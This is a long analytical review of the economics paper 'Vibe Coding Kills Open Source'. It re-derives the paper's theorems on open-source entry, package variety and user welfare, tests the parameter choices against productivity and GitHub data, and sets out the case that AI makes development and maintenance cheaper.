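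If $\theta = 1.2$ and 70 percent of users again work through AI, entry falls to 32 percent of its old level and variety to 30 percent, about as badly as before. But average quality rises by 3 percent, and users are 25 percent better off. In that case vibe coding would shrink open source by more than two thirds and still benefit its users. The paper's title refers to the shrinking of open source, while the abstract's claim that welfare falls concerns the effect on users.

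Koren and colleagues argue that $\theta$ should be larger because two ways of using the same package are more alike than two different packages. This is convincing for Ben, who could do either, but less so for a clinic receptionist who can't program and so can't use the documentation in place of an agent. They also cite how quickly programmers took up AI, but acknowledge that fast adoption could also mean that $\zeta$ is large, in which case it would be weak evidence about $\theta$.

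### Whether the bar for sharing rises or falls

In their introduction, Koren and colleagues write that AI-mediated use "raises the quality threshold for sharing" and that the average quality of shared packages falls. Both cannot happen in their model, because average quality is always the threshold times the constant $\Lambda$. Theorem 3 implies that the threshold falls, and average quality falls with it. In the example, the threshold drops from 1.71 to 1.63, and developers share 23 percent of their projects instead of 20 percent.

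When developers foresee the smaller reward that results from users switching to agents, they start only 129 projects. With so few competitors, weaker packages attract enough users to be worth sharing, and the cutoff falls below its original level. The claim in the introduction would be correct if the number of projects stayed fixed. If developers had already built all 500 projects when users switched, the reward would support only 30 shared packages, and the cutoff would rise to 2.55.

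At these values, the entire 36 percent fall in user utility comes from the 371 projects that nobody starts. If all 500 projects were still built, users would be as well off as before AI. The loss of 70 packages would cut their utility by 55 percent, but the higher cutoff would raise average quality by 49 percent and agents would make each package 49 percent more useful, which together would offset the loss exactly. The exact offset is a coincidence of the numbers. With $\theta = 4$, user utility would fall by about 10 percent even if entry did not change.

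### What happens to maintainers' effort

The model predicts how many projects developers start, how many they share and how good those projects are. It doesn't predict whether maintainers will work less or take less care, because it has no variable for the hours they put in after release. Upkeep is part of the fixed sharing cost, $\tau$, which a developer either incurs in full or avoids by not sharing. A developer who gets half as much out of sharing therefore can't respond by answering half as many questions.

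The model also fixes each package's quality with one random draw, so Ben's report about leap years adds to Ana's reward but doesn't improve the calendar. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) summarizes the model as predicting a loss of the "feedback and returns" that support maintainers, but the model's equations include only the returns. If bug reports also make software better, losing them would do harm that Theorem 3 leaves out.

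Koren went further in comments to the technology site The Register, quoted in PC Gamer's *'Vibe coding kills open source' claims new paper*, saying that maintainers of marginally successful projects "may lose their motivation and stop contributing". This is plausible, and a small change to the model would produce something like it. If maintainers had to incur the sharing cost again each year, the weakest 70 of the 100 packages in the example would no longer be worth maintaining after the reward fell. But the published model doesn't include these repeated decisions.

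Koren also said that it would be harder for promising projects to get past the "cold start problem", the difficulty of attracting users before anyone has heard of a project. The model has no cold start, because a new package immediately gets as many users as its quality warrants. Catovic includes one in an extension, where products that are already popular attract more of the newly available attention.

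In the model, maintainers suffer because users stop contacting them, though other writers have read it as an account of overwork. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on the practice, cites the closure of cURL's bug bounty, which paid people who found security holes, as a real instance of the model's prediction. But cURL had the opposite problem, because too many people were sending it worthless reports. According to *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026), cURL ended the program in January 2026, after AI-generated submissions had pushed the share of valid ones down to about 5 percent by July 2025.

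AI can increase or reduce the work of maintaining open-source projects. Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, found that GitHub's AI tool for reviewing proposed code changes sped up the review of changes from people, but also encouraged more submissions, many of them from bots, and added to maintainers' burden overall. Balter (2026), in *AI made open source fun again*, reports that a 15-year-old WordPress add-on became easier to maintain because agents took over the chores and their work takes only minutes to review. The model could represent either effect only as a change in the sharing cost, which Theorems 2 and 3 hold fixed.

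### Why the "long run" has no date

The two theorems differ in their assumptions about who uses AI and whether the reward falls, and neither models the passage of time. The labels are also unusual for economics, where the short run normally means a period too brief for firms to enter or leave a market, whereas entry adjusts completely in Theorem 2. The case with a fixed number of projects comes closest to the usual meaning. The bar for sharing rises in that case, but the paper has no theorem about this case.

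Koren and colleagues connect the two cases by suggesting that developers adopt AI first, users follow, and the reward then erodes. This order may be right, but it does not follow from the equations, which compare a world without AI with one in which everyone has finished adjusting to a given share of AI-mediated use. Predicting when the decline will happen would require knowing how fast $\zeta$ will rise, how soon developers will notice the lower reward, and how long existing packages will remain usable after their maintainers leave.

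"Vibe Coding Kills Open Source" says the decline "can be rapid" because of the feedback between existing and new software. In the model, that feedback makes the decline somewhat larger but does not affect its speed. 404 Media's *Vibe Coding Is Killing Open Source Software, Researchers Argue* opens with the claim that the killing is "happening faster than anyone predicted", but the theorems give no rate to check this against. Koren was more cautious, telling The Register that he did not expect large projects to disappear overnight.

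## How much AI-mediated users would have to contribute

Theorem 3 assumes the extreme case in which a maintainer gains nothing from a user who works through an agent. But Ben's employer might pay Ana for a support contract regardless of how its staff use the calendar, or the company that runs the agent might pay her whenever the agent installs her package. In Theorem 4, Koren and colleagues therefore work out how much of the old reward maintainers must keep for developers to start as many projects as before AI. The theorem leads to two requirements, both of 84 percent.

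AI-mediated users would have to contribute far less just to leave users as well off as before. The paper does not calculate this amount, and this report derives the user utility results below, and all the dollar figures, from the paper's equations. The example is still one million users worth a dollar each, with 500 projects and 100 shared packages before AI.

### How far the reward can fall

Let $\pi_0$ be the reward per user before AI and $\pi$ the reward afterwards. Since entry responds about 3.3 times as strongly to the reward as to usefulness, a 1 percent gain in usefulness can make up for losing only 0.3 percent of the reward. In symbols, entry stays at or above its old level if

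$$\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}\right)^{1+\beta/\sigma-\beta/\gamma} u^{\beta} \ge 1.$$

Substituting $u = (1-v)^{-1/\theta}$ and solving for the reward gives Theorem 4:

$$\frac{\pi}{\pi_0} \ge (1-v)^{\omega}, \qquad \omega = \frac{1/\theta}{1/\beta + 1/\sigma - 1/\gamma}.$$

The paper also uses $\omega$ for an unrelated exponent, but this section uses it only in the sense above. At the preferred values with $\theta = 3$, $\omega$ is 0.1. When 70 percent of users work through AI, the reward can fall to $0.3^{0.1}$, or 89 percent of its old level. Ana can lose 11 cents of each dollar, whereas under Theorem 3 she loses 70 cents.

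The development cost falls by the same 11 percent. Agents directly reduce it by a little over 12 percent, but having fewer shared packages to build on offsets about one percentage point of that saving.

### Splitting the reward

To apply the theorem to actual sources of income, Koren and colleagues divide the old reward into two parts. A share $\alpha$ does not depend on how people use the software, and their examples are enterprise licensing and foundation grants. The remaining $1-\alpha$ does depend on it. Direct users bring in this second part in full, while AI-mediated users bring in only a fraction $1-\rho$ of it. The lost fraction, $\rho$, is the vibe discount. Adding up the parts gives

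$$\frac{\pi}{\pi_0} = 1-(1-\alpha)\rho v.$$

Suppose 20 cents of Ana's dollar come from licences that companies pay for regardless of how their staff use the calendar, so $\alpha = 0.2$. The other 80 cents come from people who visit her website. If an AI-mediated user brings in 20 of those 80 cents, $\rho$ is 0.75. With 70 percent of users on agents, Ana receives an average of 58 cents per user, with 20 coming from licences, 24 from direct users and 14 from AI-mediated users.

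Only the product $(1-\alpha)\rho$ affects the result, so independent income and payments from AI-mediated users can replace each other. Combining the formula with Theorem 4 gives the paper's Corollary 3, the condition for keeping entry at its old level:

$$(1-\alpha)\rho v \le 1-(1-v)^{\omega}.$$

At a vibe-coding share of 70 percent, the product can be at most 0.16. Ana's is 0.6.

### The two 84 percent figures

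In Corollary 4, all of the reward depends on use, so $\alpha$ is 0. The permitted loss averages 11 cents per user. Only the 70 percent who switched to AI-mediated use cause that loss, so each of them can bring in about 16 cents less than the dollar a direct user brings in. Koren and colleagues conclude that AI-mediated users must contribute at least 84 percent of what direct users do.

Corollary 5 covers the opposite case, in which AI-mediated users contribute nothing to the part of the reward that depends on use, so $\rho$ is 1. At least 84 percent of the reward must then come from sources that don't depend on use. The percentage is the same in both cases because the limit applies to $\rho$ multiplied by the share of the reward that depends on use.

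The second figure is a percentage of the old reward. For each dollar of that reward, maintainers would now receive 84 cents from independent sources and about 5 cents from the remaining direct users, for a total of 89 cents. Independent sources would therefore supply about 95 percent of the new total.

The 84 percent figure describes a mix of income that would have protected entry if maintainers had already had it before AI, not the amount of new money needed. Suppose instead that the whole million dollars in the example came from direct users, and that 700,000 of them now use agents and contribute nothing. The total falls to 300,000 dollars. Raising it to 887,000 takes 587,000 dollars of new money, or 59 percent of the old reward. If the AI-mediated users paid it themselves, each would owe 84 cents, as in Corollary 4. In the model, entry is the same whether they or someone else pays.

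How the money reaches maintainers matters because the model multiplies the reward by the number of users. A licence fee for each user fits this, but a fixed sum that a foundation pays to a few chosen maintainers does not. Koren and colleagues count foundation grants as part of $\alpha$ here, although their discussion of Theorem 1 treats such grants as lowering the development cost. A grant meets the requirement of Corollary 5 only if it grows with the number of people who use the package.

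### Keeping users as well off as before

Suppose the reward falls by just enough to leave user utility where it was. The development cost depends only on the cost of labor and on user utility, so it stays the same too. Entry is proportional to the reward divided by the development cost, so it falls by the same percentage as the reward. Variety always does. Developers therefore share the same fraction of their projects as before, and average quality does not change. User utility then depends only on the loss of variety and the gain in usefulness, which must cancel:

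$$u\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}\right)^{1/\sigma} = 1.$$

Users are therefore at least as well off as before AI if

$$\frac{\pi}{\pi_0} \ge (1-v)^{\sigma/\theta}.$$

At the preferred values with $\theta = 3$, the exponent is 0.5 instead of 0.1. If 70 percent of users work through agents, the reward can fall by 45 percent, from \$1 to 55 cents. AI-mediated users need to contribute about 35 percent of what direct users do, and the new money needed falls from \$587,000 to about \$248,000.

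Developers would start 274 projects instead of 500 and share 55 packages instead of 100. Users would have 45 percent fewer packages to choose from, but the packages would be just as good on average, and agents would make each one 49 percent more useful.

User utility is an average, though. Someone who never uses an agent would get the smaller selection without the convenience, and that loss of variety alone would lower their utility by about a third.

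The table shows what each AI-mediated user must contribute, as a percentage of what a direct user does, when maintainers have no independent income.

| Share using AI, $v$ | To keep entry at its old level | To keep user utility at its old level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 88% | 46% |
| 0.5 | 87% | 41% |
| 0.7 | 84% | 35% |
| 0.9 | 77% | 24% |

The required contribution falls as more people use agents, because in the model agents attract more users only by becoming more productive. The total new money needed to keep users as well off as before never exceeds a quarter of the old reward, whatever the vibe-coding share, but the total needed to keep entry at its old level can reach 70 percent of that reward.

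### Whether to protect entry or users

Koren and colleagues present the 84 percent requirements as conditions for sustaining entry, and they apply only to entry. If AI-mediated users contributed 84 percent, users would be 44 percent better off than before AI. The 35 percent figure is the relevant one for the abstract's other claim, that vibe coding makes users worse off.

According to the paper, new ways of paying maintainers should preserve the "current scale", which could also mean the number of shared packages. In that case even 84 percent is too little, because the number of packages falls in proportion to the reward and 11 of the 100 would disappear. Keeping all 100 would require AI-mediated users to contribute as much as direct users.

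There are good reasons to prefer protecting users over protecting entry. Entry counts every package developers attempt, and in the example they share only one in five. An unshared package benefits nobody except perhaps its author. If better tools let people do as much with 55 packages as they once did with 100, the other 45 no longer justify their cost by the model's own measure.

The case for protecting entry depends mostly on things the model leaves out. 404 Media raised one such worry in a subheading, asking who will produce "the next Linux" if the maintainers of small projects give up. In the model, the chance that a project turns out to be exceptional is fixed, so 45 percent fewer attempts means 45 percent fewer exceptional projects. User utility already includes their value to people who use them as packages, but not what a project like Linux might be worth decades later or what its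 contributors learn from working on it.

Protecting entry is also safer if the gain from AI is smaller than the model assumes. Suppose 70 percent of users switched to agents because their employers told them to, and packages became no more useful. User utility would fall by 36 percent if those users contributed 35 percent of what direct users do, but by only 9 percent if they contributed 84 percent.

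Neither old level is ideal. Theorem 1 implies that developers were probably starting too few projects even before AI, so returning to the old level of entry would still leave too few.

### The threshold in the paper's conclusion

Koren and colleagues call the vibe discount the critical threshold in their conclusion and write that quality declines with adoption when $\rho$ exceeds $\sigma/\theta$. At $\theta = 3$, $\sigma/\theta$ is 0.5, far above the 0.16 that keeps entry at its old level. The two numbers differ because the threshold in the conclusion concerns average quality, which rises and falls with user utility in these comparisons.

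The threshold is exact only when few people use agents. Suppose maintainers have no independent income and the first 1 percent of users switch to agents. Packages become $1/\theta$ percent more useful on average. The reward and variety each fall by $\rho$ percent, and the loss of variety lowers user utility by $\rho/\sigma$ percent. The gain and the loss cancel when $\rho = \sigma/\theta$.

If $\rho$ is below this value, users gain at every level of adoption. If it is above, they lose at first but may recover as adoption grows, because each further switch to agents adds more to usefulness than the one before. At a vibe-coding share of 70 percent, users are no worse off than before AI if $\rho$ is at most 0.65. At 90 percent, the limit is 0.76.

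A vibe discount of 0.6 is above the paper's threshold but would do little harm to users. Their utility would fall by less than 2 percent, then return to its old level once 56 percent of them worked through agents. The table shows how much worse the temporary loss gets as $\rho$ approaches 1, with utility and entry given as multiples of their levels before AI.

| Vibe discount, $\rho$ | Lowest user utility | Share using AI at the lowest point | Share at which utility recovers | Entry when utility recovers |
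|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.98 | 33% | 56% | 0.67 |
| 0.7 | 0.94 | 57% | 82% | 0.43 |
| 0.8 | 0.85 | 75% | 94% | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.68 | 89% | 98.8% | 0.11 |

### Why total collapse requires a discount of exactly 1

When $\rho$ is 1 and maintainers have no independent income, user utility keeps falling toward zero as the last direct users leave. Koren and colleagues call this collapse inevitable under the traditional business model. But if $\rho$ is even slightly below 1, utility eventually recovers as $v$ approaches 1, because the loss of reward is limited while the usefulness of packages grows without bound. With $\rho = 0.9$, for example, the reward never falls below 10 cents per user.

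Independent income has the same effect. Koren and colleagues write that revenue from channels such as enterprise licensing can slow the decline but cannot prevent collapse when $\rho$ is 1. Their formula contradicts this. If $\alpha$ is 0.1 and $\rho$ is 1, the product $(1-\alpha)\rho$ is 0.9, the same as if AI-mediated users contributed a tenth of what direct users do, so the reward again stops falling at 10 cents.

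The recovery comes so late that it matters little in practice. With $\rho = 0.9$, user utility falls by 32 percent before it starts to rise, and it passes its original level only when $v$ exceeds about 0.988. At that point, 80 out of every 81 users work through an agent, and AI-mediated use is 4.3 times as productive as direct use. In the example, 11 shared packages would remain.

As a rough comparison, AI World (2026) found that the share of code contributions co-authored by an AI agent across one million open-source repositories rose from 2 percent in October 2025 to 10 percent in May 2026. This figure measures contributions to open-source projects, and the share of people who use packages through agents could be much higher. The growth is fast, but a share of 98.8 percent would have to include the users with the strongest reasons to read the documentation themselves.

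Entry would recover only with a far higher share of users working through agents. With $\rho = 0.9$, entry falls to its lowest point, one ninth of its original level, when users are back where they started. When 99.9 percent of users work through agents, entry is still only 13 percent of its original level. For entry to recover fully, the share of direct users would have to fall to about one in ten billion, which is less than one person in the world's population.

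## Where the model's numbers come from, and which of them decide the result

The predictions so far use four preferred values: β = 1/3 for the share of existing software in new software, γ = 3 for the tail of project quality, σ = 1.5 for package substitutability and θ = 3 for mode substitutability. Only γ comes from data on open source. Koren and colleagues take the other three from studies of firms, video games and early coding assistants. The paper does not report the sensitivity results below, but they follow from its equations.

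### Existing software as an ingredient

Production-function studies estimate how much a firm's output rises when it uses 1 percent more of some input. Koren and colleagues cite estimates of 0.6 to 0.7 percent for labor, and of 0.03 to 0.36 percent for software and other intangible assets at technology firms. They treat the software effect as about half the labor effect, which makes β, software's share of the two combined, one third. That uses the top of the software range, and the bottom would put β at about 0.04.

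*Is Software Eating the World?* (Aum and Shin, 2022), one of the two sources for β, finds that Korean firms substitute between software and labor quite easily, with an elasticity of 1.7. The model's formula for development costs assumes an elasticity of 1. If developers can replace missing packages with their own work more easily than the formula assumes, the model somewhat overstates how much a loss of packages raises their costs.

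Koren and colleagues suggest 2/3 as an upper bound for β because roughly two thirds of developers' effort goes into the stages where packages help most. They say they also checked this value, but they report no results for it.

### What GitHub stars imply about quality

To measure how unequal projects are, Koren and colleagues rank GitHub repositories by stars and estimate how quickly the number of repositories falls as the star count rises. With a slope of 1, half as many repositories have more than 2,000 stars as have more than 1,000, and with a slope of 2, a quarter as many do. The estimated slope is 1.08 in the full sample, 1.33 in the top 75 percent, 1.80 in the top 50 percent, 2.24 in the top 10 percent and 2.07 in the top 5 percent.

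"Vibe Coding Kills Open Source" uses a slope of 2. In the model this slope equals γ/σ, so setting σ to 1.5 makes γ equal 3, and any error in σ carries over to γ.

The rising slope indicates weaker concentration among the most-starred repositories, since a larger slope means a thinner tail. The note under these results incorrectly describes it as stronger concentration. In the model, a slope of 1.08 would give the top 1 percent of shared packages 71 percent of all users, instead of 10 percent.

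The percentages also seem to refer to the regression's data points, not repositories. Each point is a group of repositories with similar ranks, and the groups get much larger further down the ranking. The "top 50 percent" contains half the points (291 of 581), so it must contain far fewer than half the repositories. The slope of 2 therefore describes a small set of famous projects, and GitHub as a whole looks more unequal than the model assumes.

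The choice of sample for the slope has little effect on the predictions. Using the full-sample slope lowers γ to 1.62, and user utility at a vibe-coding share of 70 percent then falls to 60 percent of its old level instead of 64 percent.

### Video games in place of packages

Koren and colleagues found no direct estimate of σ for open source. Their value of about 1.5 comes from Clements and Ohashi's *Indirect Network Effects and the Product Cycle* (2004), a study of how the number of available games affected American demand for game consoles between 1994 and 2002. The more easily games substitute for one another, the less each new title adds to a console's appeal.

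Clements and Ohashi assume that players value all titles equally, although the top 5 percent of titles earned more than half of the revenue. They also find that variety mattered less at the beginning and end of a console's life than in the middle, so a single value leaves out a lot of variation even for games.

Koren and colleagues regard 1.5 as an upper bound for σ because packages are probably less substitutable than games. That seems right for a calendar and an encryption tool, which do different jobs. But two calendar packages may well be closer substitutes than two games, so the true value could be above or below 1.5. A lower σ makes variety more valuable and its loss more harmful.

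### Early coding assistants and the switch to AI

To estimate θ, one needs to know how much AI helps and how many people use it. Rearranging the formula for the productivity multiplier gives

$$\theta = \frac{-\ln(1-v)}{\ln u}.$$

Koren and colleagues cite experiments in which coding assistants raised productivity by 26 to 56 percent. They report that these gains and "observed adoption shares" imply a θ of about 2.8, but they don't give the shares. A 56 percent gain with 71 percent of users on AI would produce 2.8, and so would a 26 percent gain with 48 percent of users. But a 56 percent gain with 48 percent of users would produce 1.5, and a 26 percent gain with 71 percent would produce 5.4.

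The larger gain, "56 percent faster", is also ambiguous. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) say that programmers in the laboratory experiments finished tasks 21 to 55 percent faster. If "56 percent faster" means 56 percent less time, output per hour rises by 127 percent. With 71 percent of users on AI, θ would then be about 1.5, the same as σ, and users would on balance neither gain nor lose from AI.

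More seriously, the early assistants in these experiments mostly suggested code while a programmer typed. The programmer still chose the packages and worked with them, which is direct use by the paper's definition. The experiments therefore measured a different technology from the one in the model.

The economic model's numbers also predate recent improvements in AI coding tools. Koren and colleagues note that the best AI model tested in 2024 solved 2 percent of the problems in SWE-bench, a test built from real GitHub issues, while a later model from the same family solved 74 percent by early 2026. A 2025 trial by Becker and colleagues, in which AI tools slowed experienced developers by 19 percent, also used an earlier generation of tools.

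### Entry is robust, user utility is not

The table shows Theorem 3's predictions at a vibe-coding share of 70 percent, as multiples of the levels before AI. In rows where σ changes, γ also changes to keep the slope for stars at 2. Variety is 0.30 in every row.

| Values used | Entry | User utility |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred values, θ = 3 | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| β = 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.66 |
| β = 2/3 | 0.21 | 0.60 |
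| γ = 1.62 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| σ = 1.2, γ = 2.4 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| σ = 2, γ = 4 | 0.28 | 0.80 |
| θ = 4 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| θ = 2 | 0.28 | 0.80 |
| θ = 1.2 | 0.32 | 1.25 |

Entry falls by at least two thirds in every row, and β and γ hardly affect user utility. The two substitutabilities, σ and θ, determine whether users lose and how much, and they are the parameters with the weakest evidence.

### How large the gain must be for users to benefit

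The effect on users does not require an estimate of θ if u and v are known. Feedback between existing and new software enlarges the effect but cannot change its direction. When AI-mediated users contribute nothing, users are therefore worse off only if the gain in usefulness is too small to make up for the lost variety:

$$u < (1-v)^{-1/\sigma}.$$

When 70 percent of users work through agents, the right-hand side is about 2.2. Users gain if AI makes packages more than 2.2 times as useful, and lose if the increase is smaller. At this share, a multiple above 2.2 is equivalent to θ being smaller than σ. The break-even multiple is 1.3 when the share is 30 percent, 1.6 at 50 percent and 4.6 at 90 percent. At 70 percent, changing σ to 2 would lower it to 1.8, and changing σ to 1.2 would raise it to 2.7.

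Developers would still start far fewer projects. For entry to return to its old level at a share of 70 percent, packages would have to become 55 times as useful. This is impossible in the model because θ must be greater than 1, which limits that factor, u, to 3.3 at that share. Even at this limit, entry would be only 35 percent of its level before AI.

### What newer tools do for programmers

The most detailed recent measurements come from *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), which covers more than 100,000 GitHub developers and three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types. Interactive agents, such as Claude Code running on a developer's own computer, edit files and run tests while the developer watches. Autonomous agents take a whole task and return a proposed change.

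Demirer and colleagues identified adopters from Microsoft's usage and subscription records and from traces that the tools leave on GitHub. They compared each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active exactly one year earlier. Comparing adopters with other developers in the same year would have been less reliable, because many who seemed not to use AI could have been using it privately.

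The table gives the effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved set of changes, a pull request is a request for a project to accept changes, and a release is a packaged version of the software. The last row gives the total effect of all three generations as a multiple of output without AI.

| Tool | Lines of code | Commits | Pull requests | Projects worked on | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
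| Autocomplete | +228% | +36% | +11% | +14% | +10% |
| Interactive agents | +741% | +109% | +65% | +26% | +20% |
| Autonomous agents | +658% | +34% | +72% | +14% | none |
| All three together | 17.3 times | 2.8 times | 2.5 times | 1.5 times | 1.3 times |

Autonomous agents have no entry for releases because they could not publish one themselves.

Developers may adopt a new tool just when they are about to be busy, which would make any tool look productive. To check this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same comparison for Docker, a tool without AI that packages software so that it runs on any computer. Commits rose by 23 percent in the long run after developers adopted it. Some of the measured effect of AI could therefore come from timing, but the increase for Docker is much smaller than the 109 percent for interactive agents.

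The estimates for releases are less reliable. They cover only developers who had published a release in the weeks before adoption, which excludes most of the sample. The effect was 29 percent for adopters of Claude Code and close to zero for adopters of GitHub's interactive agent and OpenAI's Codex.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the work people still do at each stage, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to publish. A reviewer with no extra time can make only limited use of more code. Their formula, with values fitted to the autocomplete data, implies that even unlimited output from one stage would raise the next stage's output by at most 59 percent if people put in no more effort there.

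These limits may loosen as models improve. In *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Eastwood quotes Demirer as saying that some bottlenecks are "truly technical and mechanical tasks", which people have to finish because AI is not good at them. Claude Code's effect on early adopters' commits also rose sharply after Anthropic released a stronger model, Opus 4.5, in November 2025. The study covers people who adopted the tools by December 2025, so it provides little evidence about the models of late 2026.

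### Which of these gains the model needs

The multiplier u stands for usefulness to users. Ben wants a booking page that works, and extra lines of code are worth nothing to him until it does. Finished software is therefore a better guide to u than the amount of code written, and switching between these two measures reverses the model's prediction for users. The next table shows the model's results for four of the measured effects at a vibe-coding share of 70 percent.

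| Measure used for u | u | Implied θ | Entry | User utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | 2.8 | 1.2 | 0.33 | 1.29 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 | 1.3 | 0.31 | 1.14 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 | 3.0 | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| Releases | 1.3 | 4.6 | 0.24 | 0.54 |

The figure for projects almost exactly matches the 1.49 that the model produces with θ = 3. The match is partly luck, because Koren and colleagues derive θ loosely, but their preferred value fits the newer data on projects better than it fits the data on commits.

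Even the figure for releases is an imperfect stand-in for u. It could be too high because part of the measured gain comes from AI writing new code, which in the model would lower a project's labor cost rather than raise u. It could be too low because the model's typical user builds scripts and internal tools that rarely have a public release. Demirer and colleagues also leave out Replit and Lovable, services aimed mainly at people who aren't developers. A clinic receptionist who could build nothing before may gain far more from an agent than a professional programmer does.

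App stores provide some evidence on whether people use the additional software. The number of new iPhone and iPad apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in Apple's or Google's store, or among Chrome extensions. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 percent. This suggests that much of the additional software is worth little to the public, although an app someone builds for personal use could be valuable without any ratings.

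For professional programmers, the evidence favors a u below 2.2 and so supports the paper's conclusion that users lose if 70 percent of them work through agents and contribute nothing. Nobody has measured u for people who couldn't program before.

### How many users work through agents

The 70 percent share is an illustration. Koren and colleagues give no data from which to calculate v, although they write that vibe coding went from near zero to "majority usage within two years". As evidence of rapid adoption, they cite figures for the share of code that AI writes. One comes from Anthropic, which sells a coding agent and so is not a typical user. Its chief executive said in September 2025 that Claude wrote 70 to 90 percent of the company's code.

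Daniotti and colleagues made a broader estimate by training a classifier to tell human-written functions (small units of code) from AI-written ones, then applying it to public GitHub projects written in Python. To produce the AI-written examples, they had one language model describe human-written functions in English and another write new functions from the descriptions. The version published in Science, *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), reports that AI wrote 29 percent of Python functions in the United States and increased developers' quarterly output by 3.6 percent. The data in the 2025 version end in December 2024, before most developers had access to agents.

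More recent studies count agents' contributions directly. Demirer and colleagues found that Claude Code alone had signed or written more than 5 percent of all public commits on GitHub by early 2026. AI World's figure for all agents, from a different set of repositories, was 10 percent in May 2026. Both figures are probably too low, because developers often submit an agent's work under their own names.

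None of these figures measures v. If Ben reads Ana's documentation, chooses her calendar himself and then lets AI write 90 percent of the booking page, he is still a direct user. If a colleague writes 990 lines by hand and asks an agent to add a calendar, which takes ten more, AI has written 1 percent of the program. But the colleague has used the calendar entirely through AI, and Ana will never hear from them. The share of AI-written code can therefore be far above or far below v. Public commits also come from people who publish code, while most users of packages may never publish any.

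The share of users who work through agents matters as much as the choice of u. If packages become 1.3 times as useful, in line with the effect on releases, users are about 3 percent better off when 30 percent of them work through agents and 46 percent worse off when 70 percent do.

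## The opposing case: cheaper development and upkeep, more users, code written afresh

Many maintainers think AI is good for open source. In *The open source renaissance in the age of AI*, umputun (2026) draws on more than a decade of running projects to argue that 2026 is the year open source revived. On the forum of Plone, an open-source system for managing websites, a developer responded that Koren and colleagues had told "only one (valid) side of the story". The developer argued that experienced programmers have little time for community projects, and AI lets them get more done in that time.

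Optimists argue that AI makes packages cheaper to write and maintain, brings open source new users, and lets people generate code they once needed a package for. "Vibe Coding Kills Open Source" leaves out AI-written replacements for packages, and its theorems about AI hold the cost of labor, the sharing cost and the number of users constant. Changing these three values one at a time shows how large each improvement would have to be to offset the harm the paper predicts.

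The baseline is Theorem 3 with 70 percent of users working through agents, θ = 3 and no contribution from AI-mediated users. In the running example, developers then start 129 projects instead of 500 and share 30 packages instead of 100, and users are 36 percent worse off. The break-even figures below follow from the paper's equations but do not appear in the paper.

### Cheaper development

In the model, AI helps developers only by making existing packages easier to build on. The cost of their own labor, κ, stays the same even if an agent writes most of the new code. Optimists have the most reason to dispute this assumption.

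A 1 percent fall in labor cost raises entry by 0.75 percent. Theorem 3 cuts entry to $0.3^{1.125}$ of its old level, so entry recovers fully when

$$\frac{\kappa}{\kappa_0} = 0.3^{1.125/0.75} = 0.3^{1.5} \approx 0.16.$$

Labor cost must therefore fall by about 84 percent, so a developer has to do in one hour what used to take six. A project then costs 300 dollars to build instead of 1,000, which matches the fall in the reward from a dollar to 30 cents. Users are also as well off as before AI. They still have only 30 packages because cheaper coding doesn't pay for upkeep, but those 30 come from 500 attempts instead of 129, so their average quality is 49 percent higher than before AI.

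Koren and colleagues write that "humans remain essential" because they design the architecture, make product decisions and oversee the work, even when agents write much of the code. They cite a 2025 survey in which experienced developers used agents but kept control of design. This is a good reason to keep some human labor in the model, but it does little to justify holding the cost of that labor fixed, because developers can be essential and still finish in a sixth of the time.

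For some work, agents already exceed that threshold. In *My answers to the questions I posed about porting open source code* (2026), Willison describes translating a library that reads web pages from Python into JavaScript in a few hours, while buying a Christmas tree and watching a film. He estimates that an expert team would have cost hundreds of thousands of dollars for two months, and suspects that its version might not have been notably better. In October 2026, the developer Theo Browne's agents translated the compiler for the programming language TypeScript from Go into Rust. The result passes nearly all of the compiler's conformance tests, according to Bleasel's *The value of open source* (2026).

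Both cases started from a finished program and a large set of tests that the agent could use to check its code. Willison's library had 9,200 tests. Ana had neither a finished program nor tests when she began her calendar. Agents are getting better at longer tasks. Malo and colleagues find that the length of benchmark tasks that leading agents complete half the time, measured by how many hours the tasks take humans, has doubled about every 129 days since 2023. But someone still has to decide what to build. On a podcast in November 2026, Willison (2026) argued that engineers' experience still matters for knowing what is possible, what is a good idea and what the trade-offs are.

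The work that remains for people limits the savings. Even if AI did everything else for free, entry would recover only if that remaining work had been at most 16 percent of the original effort. Koren and colleagues cite an estimate that about two thirds of developers' effort goes into implementation and optimization. If AI took over all of that, entry would be 59 percent of its old level and user utility 84 percent. People who adopted AI tools by December 2025 made 2.8 times as many commits and 1.3 times as many releases, which is also well short of the sixfold gain needed. Cheaper development alone therefore probably reduces the loss without eliminating it, at least for original packages.

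Agents lower the cost of writing code, but they may also reduce what its author gains from publishing it. Public code brings job offers partly because it is evidence of talent, and it is weaker evidence if an agent wrote it. An article quoted in the forum thread *Who cleans up after the vibe coding party* asks why employers should value contributions made by pointing a tool at a project. The maintainer who blogs as jmmv reports that working through agents takes away the pride of craftsmanship, and with it the desire to publish. If the reward fell by another fifth for these reasons, entry would be only 76 percent of its old level even after an 84 percent fall in labor cost.

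### Cheaper upkeep

Much of the sharing cost, τ, is the maintainer's work of answering people and keeping the code working. John O'Nolan, the founder of the publishing platform Ghost, writes in *Open Source in the age of AI* (2026) that this burden "has dropped dramatically", though he is otherwise uneasy about what AI does to project owners.

umputun gives more detail. When someone proposes a change, an agent checks whether the code is sound and whether the project needs it at all, and searches the project's history for similar requests. umputun reads the analysis, asks further questions and drafts a reply with the agent. Requests that once waited weeks or months now get much faster answers. The proposals have improved too, by umputun's rough estimate:

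| Proposals | Before | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ready to accept, or nearly so | 10% | 50% |
| Usable after more work | 60% | 40–45% |
| Nonsense | 30% | 5% |

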